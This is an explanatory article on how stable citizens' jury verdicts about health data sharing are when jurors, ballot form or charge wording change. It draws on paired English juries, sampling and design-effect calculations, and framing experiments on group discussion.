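# How stable citizens' jury verdicts on data use and AI are when the framing changes

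## What a citizens' jury does and what a stable verdict would be

A citizens' jury is a group of roughly 12 to 24 people who resemble the wider population, hear witnesses over several days and answer a set question about public policy. The charge is the question and any options the organisers offer. The verdict is the jury's conclusion, given as a vote, an agreed recommendation or both. Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, conceived the method in 1971 and ran the first jury in 1974. Crosby (2007), in *Peter C. Dienel*, credited Dienel, a German professor, with being first. Dienel had run his first "planning cell" of randomly selected citizens in 1971. British organisations began using juries in the mid-1990s, according to Bryant and Hall (2017), in *Citizens Jury Literature Review*.

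Citizens' juries are a type of mini-public, as are citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects close to 300 cases, 32 of them on health.

Advocates such as Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, describe a verdict as representing what the broader public would recommend if it could learn about the issue and discuss it. They were assessing a jury of 28 people on artificial intelligence in health care. If a verdict does represent the public in this way, another 28 people, or the same 28 given a differently worded question, should reach much the same verdict.

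### Why officials wanted more than a survey

Doctors and hospitals keep records to treat people. Any other use of those records, such as research or planning services, is called secondary use. It normally relies on de-identified data, which means someone removes names, addresses and other identifiers before researchers see the records. In many countries the law then permits research without the patient's consent if the risk of re-identification is very low. That risk is rarely zero, because a detailed medical history can identify one person even without a name.

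A government that wants to give patients a say has two main choices. It can use everyone's records except those of people who object (opt-out), or only the records of people who agree (opt-in). Many people never respond, so the default decides whether their records are used. Epidemiologists worry about opt-in because the missing patients often come from particular groups, which can make the results misleading.

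National data schemes in England and Australia had legal permission but failed because they lacked what researchers call a social licence, meaning public acceptance. The National Data Guardian, who advises the English health service on confidentiality, acknowledged "high-profile setbacks and failures" in *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023). Public acceptance is at issue again because the government's Health Bill would create a single record for every patient in England, as PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) explains.

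Surveys gave officials little guidance. *Commercial use of health data* (Tully, Hassan and colleagues, 2019) cites polls in which 68% to 83% of people would share their data for health research, but only 53% would if companies did the research, and 39% in a more recent poll. These figures do not show whether people object to profit, to weak safeguards or to something that does not happen. Many respondents do not know how the health service uses records or what rules apply. A jury teaches its members about both, but it hears from very few people.

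### A jury on patient records, from commission to report

*Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) is the fullest published account of a health data jury. Two research centres that use health data sponsored the jury. A project board drawn from the research team spent nine months writing the charge, and two facilitators from outside the board ran the event. Facilitators lead the discussion and often help the jury write its report. An oversight panel of three people from national bodies checked the design, the choice of witnesses and much of the written material for bias. The team also tested parts of the programme on seven members of the public and changed the design as a result.

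The charge described a hypothetical case in which a National Health Service (NHS) body wanted to link jurors' family doctor records with their hospital records, without names, for research and checking the quality of care. It mentioned a small remaining risk of identification. Jurors could let the body go ahead if it published its plans, add a right to opt out, restrict the scheme to patients who opted in, refuse it, or write their own answer. They then decided which of seven users should have access, from NHS managers to an insurer setting premiums.

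For each jury, the team picked 18 jurors and four reserves from a pool of 355 eligible applicants, most of whom had answered an advertisement on an employment website. Quotas matched the census for sex, age, ethnicity and education, and a further quota covered opinion. In a national survey, 52% of people had leaned towards sharing data if they could opt out and 34% had leaned against sharing, so the organisers reserved seven to eleven seats for the first view and five to seven for the second. Without the opinion quota, a jury could match the census and still start with too many people on one side of the privacy question. The quotas could not balance traits the organisers hadn't measured, and everyone in the pool had volunteered.

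Two impartial witnesses, whom the organisers asked to stick to facts, spoke on the first day. A family doctor explained what records contain, and a manager from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, explained the law. The partial witnesses, whose job was to argue, spoke on the second day. A university researcher made the case for wider use of records, a campaigner made the case for patient control, and a bioethicist gave arguments for both sides. The 2019 juries on commercial use added "balancing" witnesses, who cross-examined the supporters of data sharing on the jurors' behalf.

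After each talk the jurors split into small groups, drew out the main points and reported back. They spent more than half of the total time in discussion among themselves. They listed reasons for and against the options and ranked these reasons by vote, with each juror spreading three votes over two or three reasons. They voted on the charge itself in a private poll. The lead facilitator then put a draft report on a screen and edited it with the jurors until they accepted it as a fair account of their views. Each juror also answered the charge alone on a questionnaire at the start and at the end.

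Some juries are less thorough. Bryant and Hall cite a review of 66 health juries in which two thirds lasted a day or two, while the OECD recommends at least four full days. Two juries may therefore give similar questions very different amounts of thought before reaching their verdicts.

### How a deliberative poll differs

A deliberative poll surveys a larger random sample before and after discussion. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised it in 1988. The organisers poll the sample at home, then send out balanced briefing materials and bring people together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, agree on questions and put them to competing experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original questionnaire again. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* gives typical sample sizes of about 200 to 466 people, and presents the change in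 opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed.

Participants in a poll do not have to agree on anything or write a report, so they face no pressure to settle on a joint text, and the numbers allow proper statistics. But they can choose only among answers that somebody else wrote. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, class the result as reflective opinion on constrained options. A juror who dislikes every option can say so in the report, which a poll participant mostly cannot do.

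### Two kinds of framing

Researchers use "framing effect" to mean several things, and Druckman (2001) complained in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* that they had not agreed on a definition. For juries, the useful distinction is between equivalence framing and emphasis framing.

Equivalence framing means describing the same facts in different but logically equivalent words, so anyone who accepts one description has to accept the other. For example, if an outsider could identify one patient in every thousand from a de-identified database, a witness could say that, or could say that 999 patients in every thousand stay anonymous.

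Wording affects the answers people give when they respond alone and quickly. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, reported that consent to receive more health surveys depended on which answer was the default. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the study and found no effect of the default, but people who read a positively worded scenario consented more often than people who read a negative one. Finding out whether three days of argument would remove the effect of wording requires experiments that include discussion.

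As national policies, opt-in and opt-out differ in substance, because opt-in leaves out people who do nothing and opt-out includes them. A juror can therefore consistently support one and reject the other. The two are easy to mistake for framings of the same choice because an attentive person filling in a form may make the same decision whether the box is for joining or for staying out.

Emphasis framing draws attention to one consideration rather than another. The Manchester charge mentioned both research into better treatments and the small risk of identification. A rewritten version could open with a cancer drug that linked records helped to discover and leave the risk to a closing clause. Another could open with a data leak. Both could be accurate, but they would not be equivalent, because they would give the reader different things to think about. Frost and colleagues concede that no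 process avoids this entirely, because whoever writes the question gives some aspects more prominence than others.

### What might stay the same

The simplest check on a verdict is to run the same design with new jurors. Tully and colleagues did this in both studies, using pairs of juries with the same charge, programme, witnesses and facilitators but different members. Some difference between the two is inevitable. If 70% of an informed public favoured an opt-out, a random group of 17 would contain about 12 such people, give or take two. Two groups of 17 would differ by four or more votes about one time in five by chance. Jurors also influence one another, which can push whole groups further apart. A moderate gap in the count is therefore weak evidence of anything, and a change in the winning option matters more if the margin was wide. Agreement between paired juries is also limited evidence,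 because both juries share any slant in the charge or the witnesses.

Researchers can instead ask the same jurors the question in a different form. This happened almost by accident in Manchester. While writing their report, the members of one jury voted on parts of the charge separately, and eight of the 17 wanted the NHS body merely to publish its plans, with no choice for patients. On a questionnaire at the end of the same day, which listed all the options side by side, only two chose that answer. Splitting the question may explain why eight chose it in the first vote. But the jurors kept discussing the issue between the two votes, and one described being persuaded by an argument about rights, so we can't tell from the figures whether the result changed because of the question's form or because jurors changed their minds.

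The third possibility is to change the charge, the witness list or the facilitator. Krinks, Kendall and colleagues (2015) report in *Do consumer voices in health-care citizens' juries matter?* that British patients' groups objected that health authorities could steer a jury by setting its question and choosing its witnesses. Real juries do vary in these respects. In 2017 a Scottish jury considered whether research access to newborn babies' stored blood tests would be "in the public interest", and if so on what conditions, according to *Feasibility and ethics of using data from the Scottish newborn blood spot archive for research*. That wording points jurors towards collective benefit, whereas the Manchester charge referred to patients' control. But the material, the witnesses and the jurors also differed, so comparing the two verdicts cannot isolate the effect of the wording. That would require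 changing one element and keeping the rest the same.

### When a verdict ought to move

Complete stability would be a bad sign, because it would mean that the jury's answer did not depend on what it heard. Jurors who learn that re-identification is ten times more likely than they had thought should be warier of sharing data. A juror who would let a university use the records to study prescriptions, but would not let an insurer use them to set premiums, is responding to a real difference in who gains. These are examples of proper sensitivity, in which the answer changes because something relevant to the decision has changed. Sensitivity is improper when the answer changes without any such reason.

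| What changes | Should the verdict move? |
|---|---|
| A new fact about the risk or the benefit | Yes, if the fact is large enough to matter |
| The user of the data, or the purpose | Often, since different people gain and lose |
| The policy options in the charge | Possibly, if jurors prefer an option they did not have before |
| The jurors, drawn afresh from the same population | Only by about as much as chance and group discussion would produce |
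| The wording, with the facts and options the same | No |
| The facilitator, with the programme the same | No |

Changes in emphasis framing and the choice of witnesses are hard to classify in such a table. If a different witness raises a danger that nobody else mentioned, the jury has learned something, and a new verdict is reasonable. Any fault lies in the earlier programme, which left the danger out. But if both sets of jurors had heard of the danger and weighed it, and the verdict still followed whichever point the charge put first, the change is improper. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what information the jurors had when they voted, as well as what the organisers altered.

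Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. If they are right, there is no true verdict for a jury to miss, and two sound procedures could fairly reach different verdicts. That weakens any hope of one correct answer on patient records. But a verdict still should not change because one word was replaced with a synonym. Revel and Pénigaud themselves require that a reasonable representation of the public should not be arbitrary and should respond to real changes in what people want.

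## What happened when the same jury was run twice

Two English projects in 2016 each ran a citizens' jury on health data and then repeated it with new jurors. The first pair met in Manchester in January, a week apart, and considered the scheme for linking family doctor and hospital records. The second pair met in Manchester and York in November and considered eight uses of anonymised records; Tully and colleagues published the results in 2019. Kyle Bozentko of the Jefferson Center, an American organisation, was lead facilitator of all four juries. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* covers a later pair of juries, which dealt with AI.

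The Health eResearch Centre (HeRC) at the University of Manchester co-sponsored the first pair of juries. HeRC's *Citizens' Jury Design Specification* (2016) gives the purpose of the second jury as "to validate outcomes". It doesn't specify how much the two verdicts would have to differ to fail that test, so readers have to judge from the votes.

### Two Manchester juries on linked records

Seventeen people finished each jury. On the second afternoon they voted on whether the NHS body should be allowed to create the linked records. All 17 in jury 1 voted yes, as did 13 in jury 2. On the third day they voted on whether the body should only publish its plans or also give patients a choice, and then on the kind of choice. Jury 1 preferred opt-out to opt-in by 16 votes to 1, and jury 2 by 12 to 5. Both juries then chose among all five answers to the whole question. Opt-out won each time, with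 14 votes in jury 1 and 10 in jury 2, according to the juries' reports (HeRC and Jefferson Center, *Manchester Citizens’ Jury on Patient Health Records*, 2016, and its companion from a week later).

Both juries recommended an opt-out, but they would have led an official to expect different opposition. Three members of jury 1 wanted something else, and two of those three wanted patients to have less control. Seven members of jury 2 did, and six of them wanted opt-in or no scheme at all.

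Starting opinions do not explain this. At the start of the first day, 12 members of jury 2 favoured the opt-out and four favoured opt-in, while jury 1 was split eight to six. By the final questionnaire, 13 members of jury 1 favoured the opt-out and one favoured opt-in. Opinion in jury 2 had spread out slightly, with ten for the opt-out and three for opt-in.

Jury 2's opt-in total also hides a complete change of membership, although it fell only from four jurors to three. Sarah Clement of the Information Commissioner's Office traced each juror's answers in *Citizens’ Jury Questionnaire Results* (2016). All four jurors who began in favour of opt-in abandoned it. Three moved to the opt-out and one wrote their own answer. Of the three jurors who favoured opt-in at the end, two had started with the opt-out and one with "other".

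The juries ended closer together on the general question of whether to share data or protect privacy. By the end, 13 members of jury 1 and 11 of jury 2 strongly favoured sharing, provided they could opt out. According to Clement's analysis of jury 1, all nine members who changed their answer moved towards sharing. In jury 2, seven of the nine who changed their answer moved that way.

Each jury voted on the seven possible users of the records during the third day, and each juror answered the same list again on the final questionnaire.

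| User of the records | Jury 1 ballot | Jury 1 questionnaire | Jury 2 ballot | Jury 2 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS staff deciding which services to fund | 16 | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| NHS staff researching prescribing | 17 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| University staff researching prescribing | 15 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Drug company considering research on a genetic disease | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Private company comparing deaths after surgery for a hospital trust | 11 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
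| Local authority planning care homes | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Insurer setting premiums | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

*Jurors in favour of access, out of 17.*

The juries reached opposite verdicts on two of the seven users, the local authority and the private company. Jury 1's report lists both among the organisations that should have access, and jury 2's report lists both among those that should not. Across the two ballots, each of these users had the support of 18 of the 34 jurors, nearly an even split. If 53% of the informed public approved of a user, two juries of 17 would reach opposite majorities nearly half the time. At 80% approval, this would happen about one time in 200. The two reversals are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the juries, and mostly show how reporting a close count as "should" or "should not" can exaggerate a small difference in votes.

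The juries' reasons were much more alike than their lists. Both wanted a clear public benefit, proper safeguards, and a real need for these particular records. Jury 2 wrote a single set of objections for all three users it turned down, including that they might put profit before the public. That objection makes sense for an insurer but is odd for a council planning care homes, which suggests that the written reasons don't always explain the individual votes.

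### Eight uses in Manchester and York

Connected Health Cities, a government-funded programme in northern England, commissioned the second pair to find out which uses of anonymised records the public would accept. It planned to carry out four of the uses. The other four were commercial projects that people were discussing but nobody was running. Eighteen jurors in each city answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each use at the start of the first day and again on the fourth.

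| Use of the records | Manchester: yes at start | Manchester: yes at end | York: yes at start | York: yes at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping paramedics to recognise strokes | 15 | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| Identifying frail elderly patients who need extra care | 16 | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| Improving care for alcohol-related problems | 12 | 13 | 11 | 16 |
| Planning demand for accident and emergency services | 13 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
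| Drug company studying diabetes prescribing | 8 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Software that learns to diagnose sepsis | 8 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Fitness app for wearable devices | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Health club chain identifying members at risk of heart attack | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The stroke project was popular throughout. Even a York juror who stayed very unwilling to share data for research called it "a clear potential lifesaver".

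The two juries agreed most closely on sepsis, a life-threatening condition, although this was the use they were most uncertain about at the start. Half of the York jury began unsure about giving records to a large software company for this purpose, and only five people supported it, compared with eight in Manchester. By the end, 15 people on each jury were in favour. Support for the drug company also rose in both cities, by five votes in one and four in the other. Support for the two fitness uses fell, and jurors who rejected them mostly said that the company would gain more than patients would. Some of these jurors had been content with the drug company and the software company, so they did not object to business in general.

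The Manchester jury rejected the health club's request more firmly than the York jury, a difference that the counts of "yes" don't show. All 18 Manchester jurors rejected it, while in York 13 rejected it and five were unsure.

The two juries changed their views differently on the projects meant to make the health service work better. The alcohol project gained one supporter in Manchester and five in York. The accident and emergency project lost three supporters in Manchester, and its total in York did not change. Some jurors couldn't see how anyone would plan for emergencies, and one in Manchester had read about departments closing across the North and suspected that the data would be used to justify more closures.

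The two juries differed most on the frailty project. Of the 16 initial supporters in Manchester, eight stayed, two became unsure and six moved to "no". One unsure juror became a supporter, which left nine. In York, three of the 14 initial supporters became unsure and none moved to "no", while two opponents became supporters. Jurors' doubts were mostly about the extra visits rather than data. They asked whether frail people would find the visits intrusive, and whether the NHS had the staff and money to offer them.

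Both juries heard the same witnesses and worried about funding, but they gave the problem different weight. When they ranked the drawbacks of the four planned projects, Manchester put the lack of committed funding first, with 13 votes, and York put it third, with seven. Emphasis framing has roughly the same effect, except that here the emphasis came from the jurors' own conversation and nobody had planned it. A few persuasive people in Manchester may account for most of the drop, but nobody can check this because the organisers did not record the discussions.

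Connected Health Cities (2017) found "strong similarities" between the two juries' conclusions, and the votes on most of the eight uses support this. It also stated that a majority of both juries supported all four planned projects. This is slightly wrong, because only half of the Manchester jury (nine of 18) supported the frailty project.

The York jury was not an exact repeat, either. Its jurors came from Yorkshire and the North East and Manchester's from the North West, so the effect of changing the jurors can't be separated from the effect of changing the region. The witnesses were also giving their evidence for the second time, and some York jurors thought the cross-examination sounded rehearsed.

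### The same jurors and a different form of question

The first pair of juries answered the main question in three ways. They voted on its parts in separate ballots, then voted on the whole question with five options, and finally filled in a questionnaire with the same five options.

| Answer | Jury 1: separate ballots | Jury 1: five-option ballot | Jury 1: questionnaire | Jury 2: separate ballots | Jury 2: five-option ballot | Jury 2: questionnaire |
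|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No linked records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Publish plans, no patient choice | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Opt-out | 16 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Opt-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Other | not offered | 0 | 1 | not offered | 0 | 2 |

*The separate ballots were three different questions, so those columns add up to more than 17.*

Four members of jury 2 refused the scheme when the choice was yes or no. One refused it when the ballot also listed an opt-out and an opt-in, and nobody refused it on the questionnaire. The top-ranked reason among the four was that they did not know who would regulate the data and decide on access, which is closer to withholding consent until they know more than to a flat refusal. Jurors can't express that view on a yes/no ballot, but with five options they can ask for opt-in or write in a condition. Two members of jury 2 wrote their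 own answers on the questionnaire. Across the two juries, the conditions jurors wrote in included a stronger regulator and a fresh right to opt out at 16.

The change in jury 1 was larger, from eight votes against any patient choice to two. HeRC's *Health Data on Trial* (2016), the published booklet on the juries, records that those two came from the original eight. One juror explained the change by saying that few patients would opt out if they could, but many would be angry if they couldn't. The separate ballot on patient choice had gone nine to eight in favour. If one of the nine had voted the other way, an organiser who stopped after the separate ballots could have reported a majority against any patient choice, even though 14 of the same 17 jurors voted for an opt-out shortly afterwards.

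The discussion between the votes could also explain these changes. Asking one jury the questions in reverse order would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Oswald (2016), the projects' manager, confirms in *A question for 2 citizens’ juries* that both juries voted on the parts before the whole.

Group pressure is a less likely explanation. The separate ballots were private, and HeRC's *End-of-jury Questionnaire* (2016) promised that facilitators and witnesses would see the answers only in a general and anonymous form.

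The repeated questions give a rough measure of how much these jurors' answers varied when the form stayed nearly the same. The five-option ballot and the questionnaire listed identical answers, as did the two votes on access, but the totals differed by up to three votes, as when support in jury 2 for access by the NHS staff who fund services rose from 14 on the ballot to 17 on the questionnaire. Jury 2's drop from four refusals to one is no larger than that. Jury 1's drop from eight to two is twice as large, so it is better evidence that the form of the question mattered, or that jurors were persuaded within the day. One member of jury 1 wrote on the questionnaire that results from multiple-choice questions and from votes "varied massively".

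The choice of form also affects the headline figures. Tully and colleagues report that 33 of 34 jurors supported the scheme, with 24 for an opt-out, six for opt-in and three for publication alone, and they refer readers to the questionnaire results. But the questionnaire table shows 23, four and four, with three people choosing "other" and nobody refusing. The published totals match the five-option ballots. The error is small, and the opt-out wins either way. Reporting the yes/no ballots would have put support for the scheme at 30 of 34, and reporting the two-way ballots would have put support for the opt-out at 28. The trade press repeated the figure of 33, as in Digital Health's *Citizens’ juries back opt-out for health data* (2016).

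In the second pair, the answers similarly depended on whether the question was broad or narrow. By the end, all 18 Manchester jurors were willing to let a medical research study use their own records with their names removed, up from 13 at the start, but only half accepted the frailty project. Connected Health Cities noted that the general question and the specific ones "tell a different story". The answers are consistent, since the jurors' doubts about the frailty project concerned the service, not the data. But an official who had seen only the answers to the general question would have expected the jurors to accept the project.

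The jurors also judged whether the rules protecting the data were strict enough. Six people in Manchester and eight in York thought they were for the four commercial uses taken together. The question grouped the sepsis software, which 15 jurors in each city had accepted, and the drug company, which 13 and 14 had accepted, with the fitness app and the health club, which almost nobody wanted. The answers therefore don't show that jurors rejected commercial use as a whole.

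### How much of the difference is chance

A jury is a small sample, and the standard error measures how far the share in a random sample typically falls from the true share. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of people. If an informed public were evenly divided, the standard error for a jury of 18 would be √(0.5 × 0.5/18), or about 12 percentage points, which is roughly two jurors. About 19 juries in 20 would land within 23 points of the true share. A jury that splits nine to nine is therefore compatible with public support of anything from 27% to 73%.

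Comparing two juries gives a larger error because both counts vary. When votes are split nearly evenly, the two juries typically differ by about 17 percentage points, or three jurors.

Fisher's exact test suits counts this small. The yes/no votes in the first pair were 17 to 0 and 13 to 4, so four of the 34 votes were "no". If the two juries did not really differ, chance alone decided which jury each vote came from. Dividing the votes at random into two groups of 17 would put all four "no" votes in jury 2 in 2,380 of every 46,376 cases, or 5.1% of the time, and all four in jury 1 just as often. A split this uneven would therefore happen by chance about 10% of the time, which gives a two-sided p value of 0.10.

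Researchers usually want a p value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. The difference between one and five votes for opt-in gives 0.17, and the difference between nine and 13 on frailty gives 0.31. Two juries of 18 near an even split would have to differ by about seven votes, such as six versus 13, to get below 0.05. Only the health club comparison does, with 18 jurors saying "no" in Manchester and 13 in York (p = 0.045). With eight uses and three possible answers to each, one such result would not be surprising by chance alone.

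Oswald described jury 1 as more supportive of sharing and said that jury 2 sought more control for patients. That is accurate for those 34 people, but the votes can't rule out that the juries differed only by chance in who was selected. In the ballot, jury 1 gave more votes than jury 2 to each of the seven users, but these are not seven independent pieces of evidence, because each jury's 17 members voted on all seven. On the questionnaire, jury 2 was more generous than jury 1 to both groups of NHS staff.

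In the second pair, the number of "yes" votes in Manchester and York on the final day differed by an average of 1.5 across the eight uses, about what would be expected from two random samples of the same public. The average gap was also 1.5 on the first morning, so four days of separate discussion did not widen it, although they did shift the disagreement from the commercial uses to the NHS ones.

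This suggests that changing the jurors has fairly little effect on the verdict, but it doesn't rule out faults that both juries in a pair shared. HeRC later found one such fault in the quotas for the first pair, which balanced the number of people who leaned towards sharing or privacy but ignored how strongly they leaned. Too many of the chosen supporters of sharing held that view strongly. More than 80% of the jurors had also answered an advertisement on the same jobs website. A third jury recruited in the same way would have agreed with the first two because of the same faults.

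### How many juries a test of framing would need

The calculations so far treat jurors as independent, but jurors spend several days together and influence one another. A York juror wrote that some opinions had changed while learning from the other jurors. If one person's argument sways six others, a jury gives less information than 18 people deciding separately would.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this. It is the share of the variation in final opinions that lies between juries, and it also equals the correlation between the answers of two members of the same jury. Suppose that a jury has m members and each answer has variance σ². Adding up the answers gives m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing the sum by m² gives the variance of the jury's average:

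(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for m independent people. The second is the design effect, which is how much shared discussion multiplies that variance. With 18 jurors and a ρ of 0.1, it is 1 + 17 × 0.1 = 2.7. The jury is then only as precise as 18/2.7, or fewer than seven, independent people, and its standard error near an even split grows from 12 points to 19. Recruiting more jurors for the same room hardly helps, because at that ρ a jury of any size is less precise than ten independent people.

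The same correction applies to pooled results. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* gives percentages across three juries of 18 people each that met in 2021. If ρ were 0.1, those 54 jurors would provide as much information as 20 independent people, and the standard error would be about 11 percentage points instead of the seven expected from 54 independent people.

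The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Tully and colleagues did not aim to measure ρ in either pair, and two juries are far too few to estimate it. The usual formula gives about 0.19 for the yes/no ballot in the first pair and about zero for the final votes on all eight uses in the second. These votes are consistent with any value in that range, or somewhat above it.

Now suppose that researchers want to know whether a new wording of the charge shifts support by 20 points, from 40% to 60%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real, and no more than a 5% chance of announcing one that isn't. With independent people, the number needed for each wording is:

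(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.2² ≈ 94

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Multiplying 94 by the design effect of 2.7 gives 254 jurors, or about 15 juries of 18 for each wording.

| ρ | Design effect | Juries per wording | Jurors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6 | 216 |
| 0.05 | 1.85 | 10 | 360 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 15 | 540 |
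| 0.2 | 4.4 | 24 | 864 |

*Juries of 18 needed to detect a 20-point effect around 50%, with 80% power.*

Both English projects paid jurors £400 each. At that rate, the 30 juries in the third row would cost £216,000 in juror fees, not counting rooms, witnesses or facilitators. A very large effect, such as a swing from 30% to 70%, would be cheaper to detect because it would need only about four juries per wording. Comparing two published juries gives only one jury per wording, so the swing would have to be around 75 points to be detectable. Even then, nobody could separate the effect of the wording from differences between the two groups.

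Researchers could test the effect of the ballot form with fewer juries. At the end of each jury, the organisers could randomly give half of the members a yes/no form and the other half the five-option form, at the same time. Both halves would have had the same discussion, so differences between juries would cancel out, and about ten juries would be enough to detect a 20-point effect. This would also show whether jury 1's eight votes against patient choice came from the ballot form or from when people filled it in. The method can't test the wording of the charge, because jurors discuss the charge together for days and all need to have the same one. Researchers would need separate juries for each wording.

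## Whether discussion removes the effect of framing

Testing two wordings of a charge on full juries would be expensive, so most experiments on framing and discussion have used small groups that talk for minutes rather than days. Researchers start from two opposed predictions. One is that discussion cancels a frame, because someone who has read only about the medical benefits of linked records will meet someone whose first thought is a data leak. The other is that discussion cancels a frame only if the group includes someone who sees the problem differently. Jury organisers give everyone the same charge and briefing, so the jurors may all start from one description of the problem and never question it.

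### Groups that shared a frame and groups that did not

James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested both predictions in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), using the issue of campaign finance reform in the United States. Participants read a newspaper-style article that presented reform either as a threat to free speech or as a way to curb special interests. Some then gave their opinions without talking to anyone, while others first discussed the issue in small groups. Some of these groups had all read the same version, while others included people who had read different versions.

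Among people who had no discussion, the version of the article they had read affected how much they supported reform. This effect remained after discussion among people who had read the same version, but disappeared after discussion in groups that mixed readers of different versions. A jury with a single information pack looks more like the same-version groups.

A simple model shows why the result for mixed groups may not hold for groups whose members all read the same article. Suppose one article raises a reader's support by δ points and the other lowers it by δ. After discussion, each person gives weight w to their own view and 1 − w to the group's average view. In a group with equal numbers of readers of each article, the two shifts cancel in the average, so the gap between the two sets of readers shrinks from 2δ to 2wδ. If δ is 10 and w is 0.2, the gap falls from 20 points to 4. But if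 everyone in one group reads the first article and everyone in another reads the second, each group's average contains the full shift, and the gap between the groups stays at 2δ whatever the value of w.

People who have just talked to each other tend to end up with more similar views, so simple conformity could produce both of Druckman and Nelson's findings without anyone noticing the frame or reasoning about it. For a jury, the comparison that matters is between whole groups that started with different frames, and the experiment gives little reason to think that discussion would bring such groups together.

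The two articles were emphasis frames, which can reasonably change a person's mind. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), Druckman tested equivalence frames, which describe the same outcomes in different words and so give no good reason to change one's mind. He used problems like the one the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981, in which officials expect a disease to kill 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In the 1981 study, 72% of people chose the certain programme when told that 200 people would be saved, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die.

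Some of Druckman's participants saw one wording of a problem and answered alone. Others also read the opposite wording, or discussed the problem in groups whose members had seen either the same wording or different ones. Reading the opposite wording, or talking with someone who had seen it, weakened the framing effect and often removed it. The effect persisted more often in groups whose members had all seen the same wording.

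Printing both framings in the briefing is the useful remedy for juries, because it takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on who attends. A briefing can give, in one sentence, both the share of patients an outsider could identify and the share who would stay anonymous. Emphasis framing has no equally easy fix, because no single sentence can contain everything a person might consider.

Druckman and Nelson also questioned their participants again ten days later. By then the effect of the articles had disappeared, so the follow-up couldn't show whether a mixed discussion had any lasting benefit. Even if framing effects fade within days, that doesn't help a jury much, because jurors vote before they go home, with the charge in front of them.

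### Fifty groups discuss civil unions

Price, Nir and Cappella (2005), in *Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions*, studied the discussion itself, whereas the experiments on campaign finance and equivalence frames measured each person's opinion. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they brought together 235 people in 50 online groups to discuss whether the law should recognise gay and lesbian partnerships. The participants came from a national survey panel and had already met online about five times. Seventeen groups were conservative, 15 were liberal and 18 were mixed.

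The researchers randomly assigned each group's moderator one of two wordings. In 24 groups, the moderator introduced the topic as "civil unions for gay couples" and, about five minutes later, asked whether this was a matter of equal rights. In the other 26, the moderator introduced it as "marriage for homosexuals" and then asked about special rights. The debate lasted ten or eleven minutes. Coders counted the statements for and against recognition, and the arguments that gave a reason.

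Price and colleagues expected more opposition under the marriage wording, but the wording had no significant overall effect. Hostile statements outnumbered friendly ones by an average of 5.1 per group under the civil union wording and 3.1 under the marriage wording, the opposite of what they expected. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from a margin about 1.4 statements larger under the marriage wording to one about 5.5 smaller, so a large effect in the expected direction is unlikely.

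The average hides what happened in different kinds of group.

| Group | Wording | Arguments for | Arguments against | Friendly minus hostile statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Civil union | 3.0 | 5.4 | −6.8 |
| Conservative | Marriage | 1.0 | 6.2 | −7.9 |
| Mixed | Civil union | 2.3 | 6.1 | −7.3 |
| Mixed | Marriage | 2.8 | 3.2 | −2.1 |
| Liberal | Civil union | 2.4 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
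| Liberal | Marriage | 4.4 | 1.4 | +1.3 |

*Averages per group.*

Under the marriage wording, liberal groups made about four times as many supporting arguments as conservative groups, but under the other wording they made slightly fewer. Price and colleagues suggest that people find their opponents' language provocative, since both kinds of group tended to say more when the moderator used it. The effect of a frame therefore depends on who takes part, and an organiser who tested two wordings on a balanced sample could see no difference in the total and wrongly conclude that the wording was harmless.

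The mixed groups are the closest to a jury, and they were less hostile under the marriage wording by 5.2 statements. A simple t-test gives a p value of about 0.06. With nine groups for each wording, and several other measures that might have stood out instead, the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, organisers can't count on predicting the direction of a framing effect.

Participants also brought in frames that the moderator had left out. One mixed group given the civil union wording began objecting to gay marriage almost at once. In a liberal group asked about equal rights, one man attacked his opponents' phrase "special rights", which the moderator had not used. When the researchers split the conversations at the moderator's second question, the effects of the wording were clear in the first part, but several were no longer significant in the second. The effect of the initial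 wording may have faded within minutes, although a drop from significant to not significant is weak evidence of a real decline.

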